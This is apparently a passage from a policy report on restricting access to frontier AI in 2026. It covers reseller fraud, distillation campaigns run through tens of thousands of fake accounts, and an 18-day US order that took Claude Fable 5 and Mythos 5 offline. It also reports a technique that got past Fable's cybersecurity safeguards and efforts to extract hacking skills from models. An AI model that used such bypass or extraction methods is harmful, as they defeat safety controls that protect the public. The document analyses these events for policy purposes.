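More than half of the people the check flags are lawful users. If two checks erred independently, requiring both to flag a user would cut the number of lawful users flagged to about 99 and still catch roughly 9,000 of the barred ones. But the errors aren't independent. A Russian exile in Berlin may have a Russian card, phone number and passport, and could fail three checks for the same reason.

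Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the company's report for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period and about 42,000 (10.6%) succeeded, compared with 1,700 of 52,000 (3.3%) in the earlier period. The figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't give an error rate for the regional limits. The 99.6% of bans that weren't overturned may also include mistakes, because a lawful user may just switch to a competitor instead of appealing. Still, the success rate of appeals roughly tripled, which suggests that faster enforcement led to more mistakes.

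### Resold access

Chinese companies kept using Claude after the ownership rule. The Financial Times found in mid-2026 that Ant, the Chinese payments group, had given employees accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to The Free Press Journal. Others used it through cloud providers. Anthropic responded by increasing its monitoring and acting against "transfer stations", services that relay customers' requests through accounts abroad.

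Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the published code of research papers and found that 187 papers had used 17 unofficial services that resell access to models. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the end of the study.

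Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 models sold by three of the services. They compared the style of each model's answers with fingerprints of known models, and 11 of the 24 failed this test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers bought it from Google and about 37% when they bought it from the resellers. A fingerprint can't prove which model answered, but a drop that large means many buyers weren't getting what they had paid for.

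Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that resell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Of the 10 that charged less than the official price, 7 gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few services, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers chose services with English websites and sent every request from the United States, so their results may not apply to the resellers that Chinese customers use.

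If the Chinese market is similar, it provides less access to frontier AI than its sales suggest, because some customers are paying for a weaker model sold as Claude. Still, the low prices weaken the case that a ban makes access expensive. A reseller can undercut the official price by substituting a cheaper model, paying with stolen cards or selling its customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the use of stolen cards and the sale of conversations, but not the substitution of models. The buyer may not notice the weaker model or the loss of privacy.

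### Distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors secretly training on Claude's answers. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

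In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The September misuse report then gave much higher numbers:

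| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals can mislead because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. Alibaba's total rose from 29 million to 151 million, so the June count either came before most of its exchanges or missed them. Both possibilities suggest that the limits were not working well at that time.

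Some of the exchanges had purposes other than collecting training data. Anthropic believes that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research systems, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot reportedly did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. One Moonshot customer was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A DeepSeek customer worked with data from a Russian defence agency. So people Anthropic most wanted to keep out were unknowingly using Claude and sending sensitive material to an American company.

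These figures, like almost all the public counts, come from Anthropic, though it says OpenAI has raised the same problem since early 2025. Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them.

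Anthropic is also in a weak moral position to complain about stealing. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The comparison is a fair reply to the complaint, but it is irrelevant to whether distillation helps China catch up.

### How much distillation helps

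Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation significantly improves coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The company has an interest in that conclusion. It also argues that much of China's progress depends on copying American models, so outsiders are wrong to read that progress as proof that chip controls have failed.

DeepSeek's internal estimate is better evidence, because its staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on a competitor. In October 2026 they estimated that losing distillation completely would increase their lag behind the best American models from between three and six months to nine months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If they are right, distillation keeps one of China's strongest developers three to six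 months closer to those models, which is a lot in this field. But even a nine-month lead would be shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

The same article reports that Z.ai had planned to launch its flagship GLM-5.5 in November. American companies' blocks on distillation had already held up its development, and the new rule on rented chips could delay it until 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model in the meantime. The delay suggests that the blocks had some effect, but developers miss launch dates for many reasons, and from now on it will be hard to tell delays caused by the blocks from those caused by the chip rule.

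### What a leaky limit still does

Company limits don't keep out a well-funded developer that wants to use a generally available model. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The operator of a platform for life-science researchers in unsupported countries regained access within days of a ban in May 2026.

Narrower and stricter limits have done better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. One company's strict limits therefore protect its own model, but the country's overall protection is limited by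 its most lenient frontier developer.

A limit can also cut volume by making each account less useful. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

If Anthropic had capped unverified accounts at 100 a day, the same campaign would have needed 30,000 accounts. Most people who chat with a model would never notice such a cap, but programmers who run AI agents would have to show identification or slow down.

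The ban works best against open corporate use. A Chinese bank that wants Claude in its customer service needs a contract, technical support and some confidence that the service will continue, and a reseller offers none of these. ByteDance could pay for its engineers' subscriptions, but it couldn't announce a product built on Claude. This restriction probably matters more for market share than for military security, since a security service doesn't need a public contract.

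Company limits also affect people nobody is worried about. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Tighter identity checks would stop more of that science as well as the dangerous work. They also require lawful customers elsewhere to show a contractor their passport, and some will refuse or won't have the right document. It seems reasonable to ask for ownership records and identification before a customer can send a million requests a day or use a model with dangerous capabilities. Asking every student for a passport would add little protection, because a determined developer can find people willing to lend theirs.

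### Measuring the leaks

A count of banned accounts can't show whether a limit works, since it rises when enforcement improves and also when more people try to get in. Outside testers could supply the missing number. Suppose they open 200 accounts that behave like those of barred users, with the company's consent but without telling the staff who look for them. If the company catches 150 within a month, its detection rate is about 75%, give or take six percentage points. If it banned a million real accounts over the same period, the true number was probably about:

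1,000,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 million

So it missed about 330,000. The estimate depends on how closely the test accounts resemble real ones, and the best-hidden accounts are the hardest to imitate. A second group of testers, made up of travellers, émigrés and small firms with some Chinese shareholders, could measure how often the company shuts out people it means to serve. Anthropic could help by publishing figures on its regional bans and successful appeals separately from the rest.

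Researchers could also check whether the limits are working by repeating Wu and colleagues' tests every few months, with Chinese-language resellers included, and tracking the price of access that passes as genuine. If the limits are working, that price should rise above the official one, and more resellers should be selling substitutes. Banned operators should also take weeks to return, rather than days.

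DeepSeek's estimate also provides a test of whether the limits hold. If American companies stop distillation, the lag of the best Chinese models should grow towards nine months during 2027. A longer lag alone wouldn't prove much, because the rule on rented chips also tends to lengthen it. If the lag stays at three to six months, either some distillation is getting past the blocks or distillation mattered less than both Anthropic and DeepSeek's staff believed.

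## The June 2026 order that took two models offline worldwide

AI companies mostly restrict access to their models by users' location, and Anthropic also considers who owns a customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its two newest models by nationality. The company had no way to do that, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order stayed in force for 18 days and was the US government's first use of export law to control access to an AI model.

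### Release in stages

In April 2026, before the order, Anthropic was already limiting its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies and institutions because it thought the model too good at finding software flaws for a wider release. The programme, Project Glasswing, let the people who defend important software repair it before attackers had an equally capable model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June. The five it names (Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft) are all American. Anthropic has also mentioned international partners, but hasn't named them in its accounts of the episode.

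On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. When Fable's classifiers (small AI systems that check requests and answers) detected a risky question about cybersecurity, they blocked it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that Washington had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

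### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards that limit Fable's help with cybersecurity. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

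At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person access to one, in any country. A Canadian working in Anthropic's San Francisco office counted as a foreign person if they were on a work visa, but not if they had permanent residence. The order therefore covered some of the researchers Anthropic might need to fix the weakness.

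Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

The lawful customers who lost access were all in countries Anthropic had chosen to serve. Anthropic already refused to serve people in China and Russia, so the order officially changed nothing for them, though it did cut off anyone there who was using the new models through resellers or false accounts.

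R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on software that people can copy, but Anthropic's own servers were a chokepoint here. By midnight the company had turned off both models everywhere, far faster than any control on chips could take effect. The order's weakness was that it couldn't distinguish spies from ordinary users.

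### How dangerous was the weakness?

Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. According to Anthropic, he gave no specific details. Sacks said more bluntly that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It said that other public models could find them too, and that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Dario Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that month.

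After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had better evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model, which makes it hard to justify a worldwide ban on the basis of Amazon's findings. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, on the examples in the report. They don't show what a skilled team could have got out of Fable with a month to develop the technique, and a security official would reasonably worry about that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, though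 some had an interest in the matter because they worked for Nvidia, which had been using Mythos.

Some people suspected that the administration issued the order because of its feud with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The suspicion is understandable, though within two weeks the administration had also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such feud.

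### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In effect, Lutnick now restricted access by a list of approved organisations instead of by nationality. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

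| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, in countries Anthropic serves | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | The American organisations on Lutnick's list |
| From 1 July | The public again | The same organisations, with talks about adding others |

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. Officials could name every organisation that would have it, whereas anybody with a Claude account might be using Fable.

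The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet these commitments.

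Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. At exactly 99%, with independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Anthropic says that attempts that get through yield too little detail to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for patterns of misuse. The new classifier blocks ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often.

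The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A weakness would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that no existing tool offers, worked on many kinds of target, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. If officials had accepted such a scale in June, Anthropic's retests would have counted heavily against a ban, because the first criterion compares the model with existing tools.

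By 30 June the licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have Mythos 5. So the first organisations to get the model back were all American, and any foreign bank or power company in the programme had to wait for talks it had no part in.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first because the administration had asked it to. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners. But in a statement that day, a developer, evidently OpenAI, said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statement without naming the company. OpenAI expected to release the model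 more widely within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

The request fits an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. They may not feel free to refuse when Commerce has just shut down a competitor's product.

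Unlike a recall, staged release doesn't take away a tool people already use, and it gives defenders a head start on attackers. But other countries have no obvious legal remedy for the delay. Anthropic's customers could at least challenge an order in court, whereas a foreign hospital still waiting for GPT-5.6 has no order to challenge, because OpenAI agreed to a request.

### Is using a model an export?

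Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company as soon as the company receives it. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This time Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in certain countries.

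The second power fits the stated fear, but it concerns a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. The first is broader, but Congress attached conditions to it. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice as required, and if not, why it thought it could skip those steps. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

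Both powers also require an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer leaves them. Mayer Brown argues that three BIS opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, exempt software used this way if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

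The rule about foreigners inside the United States raises a similar problem because it applies only if someone "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule where BIS explained that potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code.

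Commerce could answer that access amounts to a release because users can distill the model. The essay has a good reply, which compares distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be strange to treat distillation, which is also laborious, more strictly.

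Rozenshtein suggests a stronger theory for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore be an export, and the answer does leave the country. But this theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To ban all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which was in dispute.

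The November rule on rented chips avoided this problem by controlling shipments of chips to data centres instead of customers' remote use of them. Officials may have found chips easier to regulate, but they passed up an early chance to turn the theory behind the June order into a general rule.

### The bill and the lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of this by letting BIS regulate remote access to items already under its rules. Its sponsor, the Republican Michael Lawler, wrote it with China's use of rented chips in mind. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two senators from each party had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a month earlier. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration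 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that only the House had approved the measure by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That inference is fair, though legislators also write laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims. Even if the bill passed, BIS would have to establish that a model like Fable is an item under its rules. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has just removed the closest category, which covered model weights.

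The courts haven't settled the question either. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a separate law protects the free flow of information across borders. It also called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That seems a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for only three days.

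Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. One of its lawyers says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She has a client's case to defend, but she is right that the law has not changed. Commerce could send the same letter again, and a short ban would probably end before a court could rule on it.

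### Reactions abroad and among customers

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, although the order was meant to protect against Chinese and Russian spies.

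Some customers could have been relying on Fable without choosing it, because some business software automatically switches to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, check which foreign employees could access them, and redirect the requests. It also warned that moving to another model could require new checks on contracts, data handling and accuracy. For example, a hospital that has tested one model on its own records may need to test the replacement too, since it could make different mistakes.

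The outage was very long by the standards of online services. A common promise in cloud contracts is that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows 8.76 hours of failure a year. Eighteen days is 432 hours:

432 ÷ 8.76 ≈ 49 years of permitted failure

Customers who had kept a second model ready could switch the same evening, and Opus 4.8 was an easy replacement for most of them.

### What it means for the three views

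People who want to keep frontier AI among allies can fairly say that cutting off access worked. Anthropic turned off two models worldwide in less than seven hours, while Nvidia couldn't find 50,000 chips in its first audit of Megaspeed. That supports selling access rather than weights or hardware. But the order affected allies as much as rivals, and it would have done little to restrict the particular abilities described in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model had them too. A model with abilities that nobody else could match would be a better test of the case for keeping frontier AI among allies.

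The episode was mostly bad news for supporters of wide export, because their customers have now seen a cabinet secretary withdraw a product without notice or a detailed explanation. His quick reversal offers some comfort. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry, so Washington had a commercial reason to settle. That reason protects customers of a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, but it would do much less for a small country that lost access on its own. The order also did not affect American chips already in foreign data centres, so a country that had bought hardware as well as a subscription kept the hardware.

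The order gave advocates of national independence in AI their clearest example yet, although several of the usual remedies wouldn't have helped. A local data centre running Fable would still have lost it, because Anthropic needed a licence for foreign use anywhere. An open-weight model on local machines would have kept working. American organisations regained access first, which gave some support to the argument about fairness.

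It is harder to judge from these 18 days how much a cut-off would hurt. The models had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on them, and the older Claude models worked throughout. Customers therefore lost at most a few months of AI progress. The dispute was also about cybersecurity, and Anthropic could satisfy the government by training a better classifier. If Washington cut off a country over its foreign policy, that country could not regain access through a similar technical fix.

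## Who loses access, and do they turn to other suppliers?

The customers who lost Fable in June 2026 already used AI and could go back to an older model. More than four-fifths of the world's working-age people don't use AI, and for most of them the reason is not a decision by the US government or Anthropic. Any estimate of the harm from access rules has to separate the people those rules exclude from those who lack an internet connection, money or AI that works well in their language.

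### How unequal AI use is

Microsoft provides the widest set of figures. It estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The UAE leads with more than 70%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States is 21st, with 33%.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
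|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Relative to where each group started, AI use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over about a year, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) says that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points because the South started from a much lower level.

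Microsoft derives these numbers from anonymised data on how people use its products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), which describes the method and covers 147 economies, says that relying on Microsoft's users may introduce bias. Any bias is probably worst where most people go online by phone and few own a Windows computer, as in much of the South. The estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), and these are some of the places where access rules matter most.

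The measure also counts users regardless of how much they use AI, so a student who asked a free chatbot one question in three months counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

### Why people don't use AI

Lack of internet access is a large and measurable cause. Microsoft's first-quarter report puts access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. In the South, then, about 23.4% of the people who are online use AI (15.4 ÷ 65.7). If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its internet users took up AI, its overall rate would be:

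90.1% × 0.234 ≈ 21.1%

That is 5.7 points higher than the actual figure and would close 47% of the 12.1-point gap. It is probably an overestimate, because the people still offline tend to be poorer and older than those already connected. The same calculation for digital skills, which 70.1% of people have in the North and 48.2% in the South, would close 58% of the gap. The two results overlap and can't be added, since few people learn digital skills without the internet.

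Electricity matters less on this measure, because 88.9% of people in the Global South have some. That figure includes people whose power fails every evening. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack at least one of the basics: electricity, an internet connection or a device.

Language also affects how much people use AI. The same report finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material online, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Japan's experience suggests that better language support can increase use. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, almost twice the worldwide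 increase. Government policy and other things also changed in Japan over that period, so better Japanese can't explain the whole rise.

Price mostly affects which model people use, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use some chatbot for free. A $20 monthly subscription would take 24% of a $1,000 annual income, so most people in the poorest countries cannot afford the best models even where they are legal.

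That leaves legal exclusion. OpenAI's services are unavailable in five countries of the South that have no large AI industry of their own: Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. About 180 million people live there, out of roughly 6.5 billion in the South as a whole. Suppose, absurdly, that none of them uses AI today and that on the day the bans ended they all began using it at the North's rate. The South's average would rise by:

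180 million ÷ 6.5 billion × 28.8% ≈ 0.8 percentage points

That is about 6% of the gap, and the true effect must be much smaller. North Korea's government keeps its people off the internet whatever OpenAI does. Microsoft estimates that the share of people in Iran using AI rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18% worldwide.

Including China's 1.4 billion people would make the total much larger, but China has good models of its own. If American companies offered their models there and Beijing allowed it, the main change would be which models people used.

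So new access rules could close a few per cent of the gap in the number of users, while cables, phones and schooling might close half of it. This weakens the fairness argument against company bans, but only as far as the number of users goes. Counting users doesn't measure the quality of their access. An engineer in Tehran who has to use a weaker model, or pay a reseller who may be cheating, is worse off, and nobody has measured by how much.

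Chip rules have even less to do with everyday use. The UAE and Singapore, which have the highest rates of everyday use, both faced caps on chip imports under the Diffusion Rule. But chip rules can limit a country's ability to train models or run them within its borders.

### What a local data centre does for its host

The figures give little support to the idea, often implied by governments, that hosting a data centre gives a country's people AI. Carnegie found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy, yet all three are in Microsoft's top 25 countries for AI use, and South Korea's rate of use is 40.6% and still rising quickly. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute but a lower rate of use than two of the three. Latency calculations also suggest that people can use a model perfectly well from across an ocean.

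A data centre may still be worth having for other reasons. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, is the best-studied case. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs and added $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Most of that came from construction. A typical building of 250,000 square feet employs only about 50 people full time once it is running. The state also gave up $928 million in sales tax on equipment in the 2023 fiscal year:

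$928 million ÷ 74,000 jobs ≈ $12,500 per job per year

This is fairly expensive, though not outrageous for an industrial subsidy, and some of the data centres would have come anyway. Local governments did better than the state because they can tax the buildings and machines every year. In one county, data centres supply nearly a third of local revenue.

The grid bears most of the strain from data centres. Heyes describes how several Virginia data centres disconnected at once in March 2025, leaving the network with surplus power and forcing operators to cut generation quickly to prevent failures. Moving sites away from cities reduces that danger but requires more power lines. Cooling takes either water or extra electricity, so a dry country can save water only by burning more fuel.

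A poorer host would get a worse deal than Virginia for at least two reasons. First, chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost, and almost all of that money goes abroad. A $32 billion site would leave about $6 billion to $10 billion for buildings, power and cooling, and part of that would go to foreign contractors. Second, power is scarcer. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, enough for 876,000 households that each use 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A customer that size can help pay for a grid that has spare power, but in a country where a tenth of the population has no electricity, the government would be putting the data centre's supply ahead of homes.

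The host does gain legal control of data. Heyes reports a growing worry in the Global South that companies collect data there, process it abroad and use it to improve services for richer countries. A law restricting where data goes can address that only if someone is willing to build locally. A small country that mainly wants AI in its clinics would do better to spend on network connections, and perhaps a few servers for its most sensitive records, than to subsidise a large data centre.

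### Do refused countries turn to China?

China mostly can't yet supply chips to countries that Washington refuses, contrary to what supporters of wide export say, because it doesn't make enough even for its own developers. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s. To fill a gigawatt site abroad, Huawei would have to take several times that many chips away from Chinese customers. It can't replace Nvidia for a country with ambitions like the UAE's, but it could supply a small showcase cluster, and the diplomatic value might make that worthwhile.

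The UAE moved towards American suppliers when G42 gave up its Huawei equipment in the hope of getting American chips. Baghdad Gherras, a venture investor there, told the BBC in 2025 that the Americans were ahead, so it made sense to bet on them. Evidently, a refusal to sell can draw a country closer to Washington if the buyer expects it to be temporary. In the same article, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute warned that China's technology is cheaper and that for many countries "good enough is good enough", a warning that applies much more to AI models than to chips.

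Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. In October 2026 DeepSeek's staff put their own lag at three to six months, and on particular tasks the gap can vanish. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July. Anyone may download Kimi K3. Running it is another matter. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and if each takes four bits, or half a byte:

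2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The model's weights alone would fill 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university or a ministry can run that many chips, though a village clinic can't, and the chips will most likely be Nvidia's. Much of what people call turning to China therefore means running a Chinese model on American hardware.

Comparing countries gives the most useful evidence of who uses Chinese models and why. In the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), DeepSeek had over 40% of the market in Russia, about half in Cuba and slightly more than half in Belarus. OpenAI and Google serve none of these countries. This lack of access surely explains a good part of DeepSeek's share, but difficulties with foreign payments and, in Russia, the government's hostility to American services also push people towards a free Chinese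 product.

Microsoft also found that DeepSeek use was two to four times as common in Africa as in other regions. OpenAI and Google exclude no African country, so their bans can't explain the difference. DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free, publishes its model weights and has had help from Chinese partners such as Huawei. An American company could compete by cutting prices, but no change in export rules would make it competitive.

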